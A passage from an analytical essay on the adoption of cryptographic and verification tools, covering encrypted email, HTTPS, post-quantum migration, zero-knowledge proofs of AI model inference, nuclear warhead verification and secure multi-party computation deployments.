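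*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky, Wiese and colleagues, 2022) measured the use of email encryption and signing across an entire university. Only 5.46 per cent of users had ever used PGP or S/MIME, a rival standard that relies on certificates. Users had encrypted 0.06 per cent of emails and signed 2.8 per cent.

Stransky and colleagues also looked at S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates. These people had the software, a common standard and a correspondent who could read encrypted mail, so neither price nor the network threshold prevented them from encrypting. On average, they encrypted 3.36 per cent of the emails between them. Effort was probably part of the remaining barrier, since people who used several email programs encrypted less.

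Weak demand is another likely cause. Whitten and Tygar note that people sit down to send email, not to manage their security, and Gaw (2009), in *Ideals and Reality*, argues that work on usability alone neglects people's practices and their non-technical reasons for adopting or rejecting a tool. Email therefore only partly supports premise 3. It shows that sound cryptography can go almost unused for decades, but neither a subsidy nor a new standard would have done much for people who saw little reason to encrypt.

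The failures of novices are also weak evidence about governments and AI companies, which can hire cryptographers. The lesson about demand is more relevant to them, because even an organisation with excellent staff may put off a tool that doesn't serve its main purpose.

### How HTTPS became normal

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. The check requires a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the site's public key. Software for encrypting web traffic existed as early as 1994, according to *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a study of web hosting.

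Twelve years later, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 website certificates, when .com alone had 40 million names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Administrators had to create the keys and install the certificates themselves, and encryption used significant computing power. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use HTTPS, which led merchants and banks to adopt it, but adoption across the rest of the web stayed below the threshold.

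Certificates became much cheaper and took much less work to get in late 2015, when Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. The EFF, a digital rights organisation, set it up with Mozilla, Cisco, the University of Michigan and other partners. A program on a website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random value. The program places the value at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt checks that it is there, which shows that the requester controls the site. Let's Encrypt then issues a certificate that lasts 90 days, and the program can renew it automatically.

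By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued over 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names and had more valid certificates in use than all other browser-trusted authorities combined (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, *Let's Encrypt*, 2019).

Browser makers meanwhile put pressure on sites that lacked HTTPS. In *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (2017), Emily Schechter, a product manager for Google's Chrome browser, described a company project to remove obstacles to HTTPS one by one. The project included Chrome's "not secure" label for unencrypted pages, which she acknowledged had taken years to introduce. A shop whose visitors see the label has a reason to adopt HTTPS even if no other site does, so in the threshold model the label acts as a penalty for not adopting. Hosting companies also mattered, because most site owners rent space from one, and a host can switch on encryption for all its customers.

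When Let's Encrypt started, about 39.5 per cent of page loads were encrypted, and by August 2016 the share had reached about 46 per cent, according to eWeek, which added that the service was not responsible for the whole gain. In the third quarter of 2026, HTTPS accounted for 95.1 per cent of requests on the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. That figure comes from TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data. Page loads and requests are different measures, but that difference is unlikely to explain most of the rise. Nobody can divide the credit precisely between free certificates and pressure from browsers, because both were present in the same years.

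The history of HTTPS challenges premise 4. In 2006, certificate authorities looked like a typical slow institution, and every secure site had to pay their fees and follow their procedures. A program later took over most of that work within a few years. A technical advance can therefore speed up adoption even when the cause of delay looks institutional, and AI might do this by taking over integration work that ordinary programs can't handle.

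Let's Encrypt succeeded by checking something easier than whether a business is honest. It certifies only that someone controls a domain name, which a computer can test in seconds. Commercial authorities had already reduced their inspections of businesses to save money, as Ozment and Schechter noted. There is no comparably simple test of whether a rival state's chips contain a hidden flaw, so approval of a treaty verification tool would be harder to automate.

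The history also supports part of premise 5. Let's Encrypt needed no breakthrough in cryptography or AI. Sponsors paid for engineers to write software and run a new organisation, which counts as deployment investment. But Let's Encrypt didn't remove every difficulty. Mayer, Krombholz and colleagues reported in *Securing the Internet, One HTTP 200 OK at a Time* that setting up HTTPS securely can challenge even experienced administrators. A March 2026 crawl for TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* still found 283,317 domains with broken certificates.

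### Post-quantum cryptography

A powerful enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that protect much of today's internet traffic and many digital signatures, though nobody is known to have built one. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these methods with ones meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Data that must stay secret for a long time needs it soonest, because an attacker can record the encrypted data now and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

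The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on a secret key and two for digital signatures. An earlier presidential memorandum had set 2035 as the target for the whole federal government. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (June 2026) set earlier dates for the most sensitive systems, and NIST finalised its own timetable that October.

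| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| End of 2027 | NIST completes a pilot migration of some of its own systems |
| End of 2030 | The most sensitive federal systems use post-quantum key agreement |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates the old public-key methods, which users may keep at their own risk |
| End of 2031 | The most sensitive federal systems use post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | All federal systems complete the change, and NIST disallows the old methods afterwards |

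A standard and a mandate exist, but putting the standard into use will still take years. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST estimates that past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years from standard to full integration. At that pace, a transition that began in August 2024 would finish between 2034 and 2044, so the 2035 target assumes a pace near the fast end of that range.

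Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains why replacing this encryption takes a long time. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old encryption, including software libraries, security hardware, certificates and communication protocols. It then needs vendors to update their products, and the updated products have to work with its other systems.

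*Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices. GAO attributed this partly to a lack of cryptographic expertise, testing plans, and ways to list the affected systems and work out the funding. It first issued the findings in a restricted report in September 2025, before the executive order, so agencies may have caught up somewhat since.

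The order directs NIST to speed up its validation of cryptographic products, which implies that the government can shorten the approval step. It also calls for a rule requiring covered federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. The federal deadlines don't automatically bind other companies, but National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* advises that a migration plan can be part of the reasonable measures that US law expects from owners of trade secrets.

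The change has gone much faster on the web. Post-quantum encryption covered 29 per cent of human web traffic on Cloudflare's network at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) and 52 per cent by the end of the year (Cloudflare, 2025). With automated traffic included, it rose from 32.0 per cent of requests in the third quarter of 2025 to 57.3 per cent a year later, according to TechnologyChecker. The encryption needs support at both ends of a connection, but most people who use it have probably never heard of it. According to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, the company enabled it for every site it serves, and recent versions of Chrome, Edge and Firefox also support it.

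These percentages overstate how far the web has moved. They cover only key agreement, not signatures, and they exclude the readiness of customers' own servers behind Cloudflare's network, which Cloudflare measures separately. Still, the agencies and the browser makers had the same NIST standards and the same years of AI progress, so neither the standards nor AI progress can explain the difference in speed. A few companies could change both ends of a web connection in a routine update, while each agency had to search its own systems and wait for many suppliers.

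Coordination tools could spread quickly or slowly. If chip makers switched on attestation by default, much of it could spread as quickly as post-quantum encryption did in browsers. But a government may not accept a rival's defaults the way web users accept those chosen by Google or Cloudflare. It would want to inspect the tool, fit it into its own systems and approve it separately, and the federal agencies are taking years to do that kind of work.

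## Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographic commitments face few of the barriers that delayed encrypted email and the post-quantum transition. Computing a hash requires no AI, and a laptop can hash a gigabyte of logs in a few seconds. NIST has published standard hash functions for decades, and two rivals could start exchanging commitments on the day they agree to. Computing time, standards and AI capability therefore can't explain why few publicly known agreements between rival companies or states depend on commitments. The reason is probably that a commitment alone gives a rival too little information.

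### The gap between a record and a fact

Suppose a treaty limits the computing power that AI developers may use for training, and a developer commits every week to a log of what its chips did. The developer could train a forbidden model, write a false log and commit to that. When an inspector later asks for the log, it will match the commitment just as a true one would.

Committing to a false log is risky because the developer must choose the lie before knowing what other evidence will turn up. If the log records 5,000 chips as idle in March and the electricity bill shows the building running at full power, the developer can't change the log to match. A commitment is more useful when there is independent evidence to compare it with. That evidence could come from inspectors, sensors and chips that the developer can't tamper with, or AI that spots inconsistencies between records. Without such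 evidence, more efficient hashing or another standard would do little to make commitments between rivals more common.

The gap closes when the record itself is what matters. Chrome, for example, rejects website certificates without evidence of entry in public logs, and the logs use commitments so that their operators can't delete an entry undetected. A certificate is data, so nobody has to compare the log with anything in the physical world.

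### Where people already use zero-knowledge proofs

Public blockchains have the same advantage. A blockchain is a shared ledger of payments that many computers check, with no bank in charge. The ledger defines who owns a coin, so a proof that it lists someone as the owner also proves that they own the coin. The cryptocurrency Zcash has used zero-knowledge proofs since 2016 to let people pay without revealing the sender, the recipient or the amount. Each proof shows that the payer had the money and that the sums balance. Services called rollups process many transactions on their own machines and post one short proof to the Ethereum blockchain, so Ethereum's computers don't have to repeat the work and users pay lower fees.

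A person's age is a fact about the physical world, but a government has usually certified it already. If the government signs a digital identity document, a phone can prove that the signed date of birth is more than 18 years ago without revealing the date. Google added proofs of this kind to its Wallet app in 2025 and released the code. By then, governments were already trusted to issue identity documents, several countries had passed laws requiring websites to check ages, and Google could install the software on millions of phones. Two governments that want to check each other's data centres have no equivalent issuer, law or software distributor.

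### Turning a computation into something provable

Proving a statement about a payment or a birth date takes little computation, but proving one about an AI model takes far more because of how the proofs work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) starts by rewriting the computation as a set of equations over whole numbers that wrap round at a prime, as the three firms' figures wrapped round at 1,000. The prover then has to show that it knows values for every intermediate step that satisfy all the equations.

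Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover has committed to four numbers and claims that they add up to 17:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 1 | 2 | 7 |

The prover extends each column along a straight line, as if the grid had more rows. Column 0 falls by one per row and column 1 rises by two, so row *x* contains 3 − *x* and 5 + 2*x*. The total of row *x* is then

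*g*(*x*) = 8 + *x*

The prover sends this formula. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 8 + 9 = 17, then picks a random row, say 4, where the formula gives 12. The prover has to show that row 4 adds up to 12. The row's entries are −1 and 13, which lie on the line *h*(*y*) = −1 + 14*y*. The verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 12 and picks a random column, say 2, where the line gives 27. The prover then opens its commitment at row 4, column 2, and the verifier accepts if the value there is 27.

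A prover who falsely claimed a total of 18 would have to send a different formula, such as 8 + 2*x*. Two different lines meet at most once, so they almost always differ at a random row. At row 4 the false formula gives 16 instead of 12, so the prover has to defend a new false total in the next round. If the verifier chooses from two billion numbers, a lie has at most a one in two billion chance of escaping detection in any one round of this example.

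Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. The prover usually generates the random choices by hashing its own earlier messages, so it can't choose convenient ones and can send the whole proof as a single file. For steps that are awkward to write as sums and products, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of permitted pairs.

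Because numbers wrap round, a prover could swap one number for another that counts as equal. If they wrap round at 31, for example, 40 and 9 count as equal. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), numbers wrap round at about 2.1 billion, and the system adds limits at every step to prevent such swaps.

The verifier's share of this work is small, but the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the model's run. Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving is so much slower than computing:

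- AI chips are fastest at low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers.
- The intermediate values take up far more space than the model itself.
- The prover has to encode and hash all of them, or process them in some comparable way, to commit to them.
- They may not fit in the processor's memory, so the prover has to keep moving or recomputing them.

Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, required about 108 billion table lookups.

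### What it costs to prove a model's output

A customer who sends a question to an AI company can't see which model answered it. A proof could show that the answer came from a model whose parameters, the numbers set by training, the company had committed to earlier. Solberg compares three systems that produce such proofs:

| System | Model | Text covered | Processor | Proving time | Trillionths of a second per parameter and token |
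|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | NVIDIA A100 | 803 seconds | 30.2 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | NVIDIA H100 | 223 seconds | 0.56 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | 0.69 |

The last column counts only the roughly 16 billion parameters that Llama 4 Maverick uses for each token. The Sable proof costs 6.4 cents at public prices for renting the processor. It takes 50 times as long as running the same model in Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running it in faster standard software.

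FlashProve is a research prototype that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Generating the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much processor time as serving the model normally.

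The headline speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the requests, including the customer's question. In the main benchmark, each proof checked only one generated token, although Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to speed. The figure also depends on handling 24 requests together. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a more efficient way to check AI outputs that shares the model's name, reports that a single request takes 58.8 seconds.

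### Why the cost fell so fast

Proving time per parameter and token fell by a factor of 40 to 64 between zkLLM and Sable, in about two years. Part of the gain came from hardware, since Solberg's processor has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and runs them faster. The proofs also differ in that zkLLM's hide the model's parameters and Sable's do not, though FlashProve hides them with a proving time similar to Sable's.

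The drop is even larger on a single model, Llama 4 Maverick. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 of its tokens, according to an Anthropic figure reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, although differences in hardware and batching may explain some of that. As recently as February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues judged zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*).

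Much of the known progress is cryptographic engineering. Solberg used smaller numbers that fit the processor's native arithmetic, proved many steps together, and recomputed intermediate values instead of storing them. Investors are funding more of this work. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable, a company that sells such proofs, raised $20 million in August 2026, and that its speed claims were early results from a single H100 GPU.

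But AI may have done some of the engineering. According to ENTER.CO's *FlashProve*, Anthropic credits its model Claude with the system's improvements, including new ways of applying tools from the cryptographic literature. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and the published speeds don't show how long its researchers would have taken without Claude. If the claim is right, it counts against premise 4, because AI progress reduced one of the obstacles in premise 3. It doesn't affect premise 1, because neither the prover nor the verifier has to be intelligent.

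### What still keeps the proofs out of use

Proofs could be practical even with a 50-fold overhead, because a regulator would not need one for every reply. The company could commit to all its replies and then prove a random sample. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 5 per cent to the total computation. If one reply in 100 came from the wrong model, the chance of 500 random checks missing all of them would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent.

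Sampling can also make each check smaller. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) had the prover commit to a record of the model's run and open randomly chosen parts of it. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds on a model with 7 billion parameters, but a check of only some steps is more likely to miss a small change.

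A harder problem is that the proofs cover a modified version of the model. AI companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the result can depend on the order of operations. A proof needs exact results, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with one that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 predicted text somewhat worse than the original, and the whole-number versions of two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard exams.

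Random checks don't avoid this problem, because the company can't know which replies the regulator will pick and so has to use the whole-number model for all of them. In Solberg's test with 32 simultaneous requests, that model produced 213 tokens per second, against 366 for a common 8-bit version. A company switching from the 8-bit version would need about 70 per cent more processors for that workload, a much larger expense than the 5 per cent for the proofs.

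Companies would also have to want the proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible and commercially useful, partly because it would help companies detect tampering by their own staff. But according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, laboratories would have to publish a fingerprint of every model they release, and neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to use the system. The main barriers to proofs of a model's output are therefore now integration and demand. Deployment investment could pay for the integration and for faster whole-number software, as premise 5 predicts.

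Proofs for agreements about training are further from practical use. Xia and colleagues list a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning, a limited form of further training. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes. At that rate, proving a month of training on the same machines would take about 83 years. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that analysts of AI governance consider such proofs promising but impractical for the largest models. Even if the proofs were faster, a proof that a company trained one model as declared would not show whether it had trained another in secret.

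Standards are at an early stage. In 2025, NIST invited proposals for zero-knowledge proofs in a draft call on related cryptography, but it had not issued a standard for them. ZKProof, an open community of researchers and companies, has held workshops since 2018 and publishes a reference document on terminology and good practice. FlashProve and Sable use different number systems and hash functions, so a program that checks proofs from one can't check proofs from the other, and a regulator would have to evaluate each separately. Standardising too early also has a drawback, because a standard based on the methods of 2024 might have tied users to proofs dozens of times slower than those of 2026.

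### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Nuclear disarmament may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning anything about how it works. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the object, keeps the classified measurements inside and displays only "pass" or "fail". Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection systems more complex and hard to certify. The warhead's owner has to trust that the device won't leak, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged it.

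Their alternative, which they published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), avoids measuring the secret in the first place. It compares a test object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through each of them onto an array of detectors in which neutrons leave bubbles. The bubbles would normally form an image of the warhead's interior. Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe how the protocol hides it:

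1. The owner secretly loads two detector arrays with bubbles in advance, in a pattern that is the negative of the reference warhead's image.
2. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind which object.
3. Neutrons pass through each object and add their bubbles to those already there.
4. The inspector reads the totals.

Suppose the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 1,800 bubbles in one detector. The owner loads that detector with 3,200 bubbles, so the total is 5,000. Every other detector also totals about 5,000, so the inspector sees a uniform grey image with no trace of the design. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 2,300 bubbles there, the total is 5,500. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is typically about 70, so a difference of 500 would stand out.

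The owner could try to cheat by loading one array with the negative of the fake. But the loaded arrays work like a commitment, because the owner must fix them before the inspector chooses. Half the time, the inspector puts the wrong array behind the fake, which exposes the deception. After five rounds, the owner's chance of escaping detection is one in 32, so Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 95 per cent.

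These early results came from computer simulations. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues built the physical system and reported it in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their detectors contained no electronics, so neither side had to trust any software. The experiment showed that the technique can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from a group at MIT, proposed a rival method that examines both the geometry and the isotopes of an object and hides the results with a physical version of a hash.

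The Princeton comparison can still pass a fake warhead if the reference warhead is an identical fake. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe the approach as template matching, which works only if the template is genuine. An inspector might take the reference warhead from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, since a country that armed its missiles with fakes would weaken its own defence. The mathematics can't show that the reference warhead is genuine, so the inspector would need access to the missiles and a record of where that warhead had been since its removal.

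No arms-control treaty is known to have used either method. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science*, past negotiations covered missiles, bombers and submarines but not the verification of individual warheads, partly because it might expose secrets. The Princeton work weakened the secrecy objection, but governments would still have to test the equipment on real warheads and agree on how to choose the reference. They have little reason to do either until they are negotiating a treaty that limits individual warheads. Weak political demand is therefore the most likely bottleneck for this tool, and better AI or cheaper detectors would do little to speed its adoption.

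## Secure multi-party computation

Farmers, employers and government agencies have used secure multi-party computation (MPC) on real confidential data since 2008. Some of these projects recorded both how long the computation took and which permissions they needed, which makes it easier to separate the effect of computing time from the effect of slow institutions.

### Beet contracts, pay gaps and tax records

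The first large-scale use of secure multi-party computation was a Danish auction of contracts to grow sugar beet, according to *From Keys to Databases* (Archer, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2018). The growers did not want Danisco, the only company that processed beets in Denmark, to see their bids. A bid shows how cheaply a grower can produce, and Danisco could have used that information against the grower in later negotiations.

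In January 2008, 1,229 bidders each entered how much they wanted to buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. Their computers split the quantities into parts for three servers, run by Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers who had built the system. The servers found the price at which supply met demand, and nobody saw the individual bids.

The auction involved nearly five million quantities, but most of the work was addition, which each server could do on its own parts without sending messages. Only the search for the right price required the servers to communicate. Demand falls and supply rises as the price goes up, so the servers could start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes about 12 comparisons for 4,000 prices. The computation took about half an hour.

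The auction mainly needed the consent of Danisco and the growers, because the bids were the growers' own. The method continued commercially through Partisia, a Danish company that has sold MPC since 2009, beginning with auctions.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council used MPC to measure pay gaps across employers who did not want to reveal their salary data. Each employer entered totals for groups of staff on a web page, which added a random number to each total. A server at Boston University added up the masked totals, and the council, which alone could decrypt the random numbers, subtracted their sum. The council learned the gaps by gender, race, job category and length of service, but no individual's wage. Each employer chose whether to submit its totals this way. *Multiparty Computation*, a 2023 discussion among practitioners (Smart, Baron and colleagues) in the magazine ACM Queue, gave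 the council as an example and said it was still using the method.

An Estonian project faced stricter legal limits. In 2014 the government noticed that unusually few computer science students were graduating, and universities suspected that paid work was taking up students' time. To test this, economists had to link tax records with education records, which Archer and colleagues say was nearly impossible at the time under Estonia's data protection and tax secrecy laws.

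The Tax and Customs Board and the Ministry of Education and Research split their records into parts for three servers. The finance ministry's IT centre, the state's Information System Authority and the software's developer, Cybernetica, each ran one server. Economists at a research centre submitted queries and received only statistics.

Estonia's data protection authority decided that the project did not process personal data, because identifiable records never left the two agencies and the results were highly aggregated. The tax board reviewed the code and tested the system on artificial data before it agreed to supply real records. The study ran in 2015 on about 10.5 million tax records and 620,000 education records, and found no clear link between working and failing to graduate on time. Researchers later used similar techniques for other questions, such as how pupils with special educational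 needs fared in the labour market.

The computation took 384 hours, or 16 days. The developers later cut this to about five hours in similar conditions, but a five-hour version in 2015 would still have needed the authority's decision and the code review, so permission was the bottleneck by the counterfactual test. MPC also helped the project get permission, since the authority exempted the project because of how MPC handled the records.

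Estonian developers also built an MPC system to detect tax fraud, but its first version was too slow. In 2016 the government decided to make companies report their transactions with any partner once these reached 1,000 euros. Companies objected to the state having a database of the whole economy. With the MPC system, the tax authority and a business organisation would jointly control what was computed. After the developers divided the work among 80 parallel processes, the system could search 100 million transactions in about two hours. In 2018 it was still a pilot with artificial data, so fixing the speed problem had not been enough to bring it into use.

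Competitors have also used MPC with very little computing. In 2011, 17 Estonian technology companies wanted to compare financial figures without handing them to one another. Three members of their trade association ran the servers, and the computation took two minutes.

### Why multiplication is expensive

The UN handbook warned that the methods then available for computing on private data were computationally intensive, dependent on special hardware, hard to program, or some combination. For MPC, most of the overhead comes from communication between the parties.

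Parties can add secret numbers by adding the parts they hold, but multiplication doesn't work that way. If A holds 481 and B holds 525 of a number, and they hold 900 and 107 of another, multiplying their own parts leaves out the products of A's parts with B's. The standard solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in the early 1990s, uses a prepared set of random numbers. The parties hold parts of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c*, and neither party knows any of the three. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal *x* + *a* and *y* + *b*, and then use the identity

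*xy* = (*x* + *a*)*y* − (*y* + *b*)*a* + *c*

Each party can work out its part of the right-hand side alone, because the two sums are now public and the party holds its own parts of *y*, *a* and *c*. The table shows the calculation for 6 times 7, with numbers starting over at 1,000 as in the example of the three firms.

| | A's part | B's part | Sum, counting round at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 481 | 525 | 6 |
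| *y* | 900 | 107 | 7 |
| *a* (random) | 350 | 670 | 20 |
| *b* (random) | 615 | 415 | 30 |
| *c* = *ab* | 82 | 518 | 600 |
| *x* + *a* (revealed) | 831 | 195 | 26 |
| *y* + *b* (revealed) | 515 | 522 | 37 |
| *xy* | 532 | 510 | 42 |

A's last entry, for example, is 26 × 900 − 37 × 350 + 82 = 10,532, which counts as 532. No one can learn anything about 6 and 7 from the revealed 26 and 37, because *a* and *b* could have been any numbers. But the parties need a new set of random numbers for every multiplication. If they used *a* twice, anyone could subtract one revealed sum from the other and learn the difference between two secrets.

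An ordinary processor multiplies two numbers in about a billionth of a second. In secure multi-party computation, the parties must also exchange messages, and if one is in Europe and the other in America, a message and its reply may take a tenth of a second. A thousand multiplications that each depend on the one before would then take 100 seconds, almost all of it waiting. Independent multiplications can share one exchange, so network delay slows a calculation with many sequential steps more than one that is merely large. The parties can also prepare the random numbers they need before the data arrive, which shortens the wait afterwards.

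Comparing two numbers is harder still in this system, because the parties usually have to break the numbers into bits first. Garbled circuits avoid most of the waiting. One party encrypts the whole calculation, step by step, and the other evaluates it without seeing the intermediate values. In a common implementation, every bit of the calculation becomes a 128-bit value, so the parties exchange far more data.

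### The price of not trusting the other side

The steps above protect the inputs from a party that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages. A party that breaks the rules could publish 196 instead of 195 in the table, and no one would notice that the product was wrong.

To prevent this, many protocols attach a tag to each secret number. The parties hold parts of a secret key α that neither knows, and for each number *x* they also hold parts of α*x*. A cheater who shifts *x* by 1 has to shift the tag by α to match. The cheater doesn't know α and can only guess it, and with the large primes real systems use, the guess is almost never right. Every operation has to update the tags as well as the numbers. The parties also have to check the prepared random numbers by using up some to test the others.

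The party that builds a garbled circuit could design it to leak the other side's input, so in the classic method it builds many circuits and the other side opens and inspects a random selection. Keeping the chance of undetected cheating below about one in a trillion takes at least 40 circuits instead of one, although parties who run the same calculation many times can spread the work of checking across those runs.

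Protocols run fastest when most participants are honest and all follow the rules. Archer and colleagues estimate that protecting against cheating by a dishonest majority usually makes a protocol at least ten times slower. Two rivals who run a protocol with no other participants need this protection because they can't count on an honest majority.

Many deployments avoid the extra overhead because their participants have little reason to cheat. The Estonian study used a protocol that assumed all three servers would follow the rules. That was reasonable because two state bodies and a software company whose business depended on the system ran them. In Partisia's service for matching buyers and sellers of securities, traders run the servers themselves and could profit from a false result, so its protocol withstands cheating as long as a majority of the servers are honest. Rivals can likewise reduce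 the overhead by bringing in a third party, if they can agree on one.

### What recent measurements add

The broadest recent measurements come from a second paper titled *SoK* (December 2025), short for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for reviews in computer security. De Viti and colleagues tested 25 protocols on four operations: comparing numbers, sorting them, multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and multiplying matrices. Most tests used three machines on one fast local network, with one processor core each. The researchers stopped any run that took more than ten minutes.

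No protocol was best at everything. When sorting 1,024 numbers with an honest majority and protection against cheating, some protocols sent less data than the fastest one but took about 35 times as long. Network speed also mattered. When De Viti and colleagues limited the network to one gigabit per second, a protocol that resists cheating compared numbers faster than a garbled circuit that does not, although both took only about a tenth of a second for 250 comparisons. A poor choice of protocol can therefore slow a computation more than protection against cheating does.

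The paper gives two reasons for limited adoption, the overhead of MPC and the difficulty of choosing a protocol. Its measurements support the view that both are practical problems, but it did not study organisations that had considered MPC and decided against it. It also compared the protocols only with each other, so its results don't show how much slower MPC is than unprotected computation. Parties in different countries would have longer network delays than machines attached to the same switch.

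Meta's experience shows how much engineering can speed up one application. The company wanted to help advertisers find out which adverts led to sales, without either side showing the other its customer records. Sanjay Saravanan, who works on the project, told Smart and colleagues that the first attempt took seven or eight hours to process 10,000 rows of data. By 2023 the system could process a million rows in two minutes for about a dollar. That is more than 20,000 times as many rows per minute, and Saravanan attributed the gain mostly to optimisation. The researchers had assembled the first version from existing software without tuning it, which makes the gain look larger than it would against a tuned version.

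Cost remained a serious problem for a larger project that Meta started with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to measure advertising across the whole internet. In 2023, processing a million rows still took 50 to 60 minutes. Engineers on Google's Chrome browser asked whether the system could handle 10 billion rows or more. If the time rose in proportion, 10 billion would take about a year on the same equipment. More machines could shorten that, but somebody would have to pay for them every time the calculation ran.

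### What practitioners blame

The published evidence on why organisations don't use MPC comes mostly from people who work on the technology. For *Exploring Design and Governance Challenges in the Development of Privacy-Preserving Computation*, Agrawal, Binns and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine experts in 2020: three cryptography researchers, two policy specialists, three people from industry and a designer. The interviews also covered homomorphic encryption, which lets one machine compute on data it cannot read, and differential privacy, which adds noise to published results.

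The policy specialists thought the technology was nearly ready for use, but people who had tried to install it were more frustrated. A researcher at a consultancy said that each client had its own systems and data formats, and that MPC did not solve this problem. He therefore doubted that a standard platform would work for his clients, though he thought a company that controls a smartphone operating system could impose one. A cryptographer warned that general-purpose tools would disappoint developers, because good performance depends on adjustments that such tools hide.

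All nine participants worked on these techniques, so Agrawal and colleagues could identify problems that arise in practice, but not how often each one stops a project. Organisations that had considered and rejected MPC might have given different reasons.

The practitioners in ACM Queue put more of the blame on the law. Nigel Smart, a cryptographer, ranked existing regulations as the main obstacle and the complexity of MPC systems second. Saravanan and Jordan Brandt, the head of the MPC company Inpher, wanted clearer regulation. Joshua Baron, who had managed research at the US defence agency DARPA, said that the technology worked and that the barriers were legal wrangling and the regulatory environment. His example was medical privacy rules, many of which are old and hard to apply to MPC.

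People who build or sell MPC have an interest in blaming regulators rather than their own product. The sources also overlap, since Smart founded an MPC company and helped write the survey by Archer and colleagues. The Estonian study partly supports their account, because the law had prevented economists from linking the records by ordinary means. But it also shows that a regulator can approve MPC under existing law.

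The same discussion suggests that demand is weak. Saravanan said many companies regard privacy protection as a cost, and Smart expected them to adopt MPC only when it helped them make money. Brandt described a project with the bank BNY Mellon in which data from another bank improved fraud detection by up to 20 per cent. Gains like that would give a bank a reason to pay its lawyers to work out an agreement, but clearer rules alone would not lead a company to adopt MPC if it expected no benefit.

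### A project delayed by paperwork

America's DataHub's *Secure Multiparty Computation* describes one project's difficulties in more detail. Stealth Software Technologies, a contractor that develops MPC, built a demonstration for a planned US national data service. The demonstration used only synthetic data, which reproduce statistical patterns in real records without describing real people.

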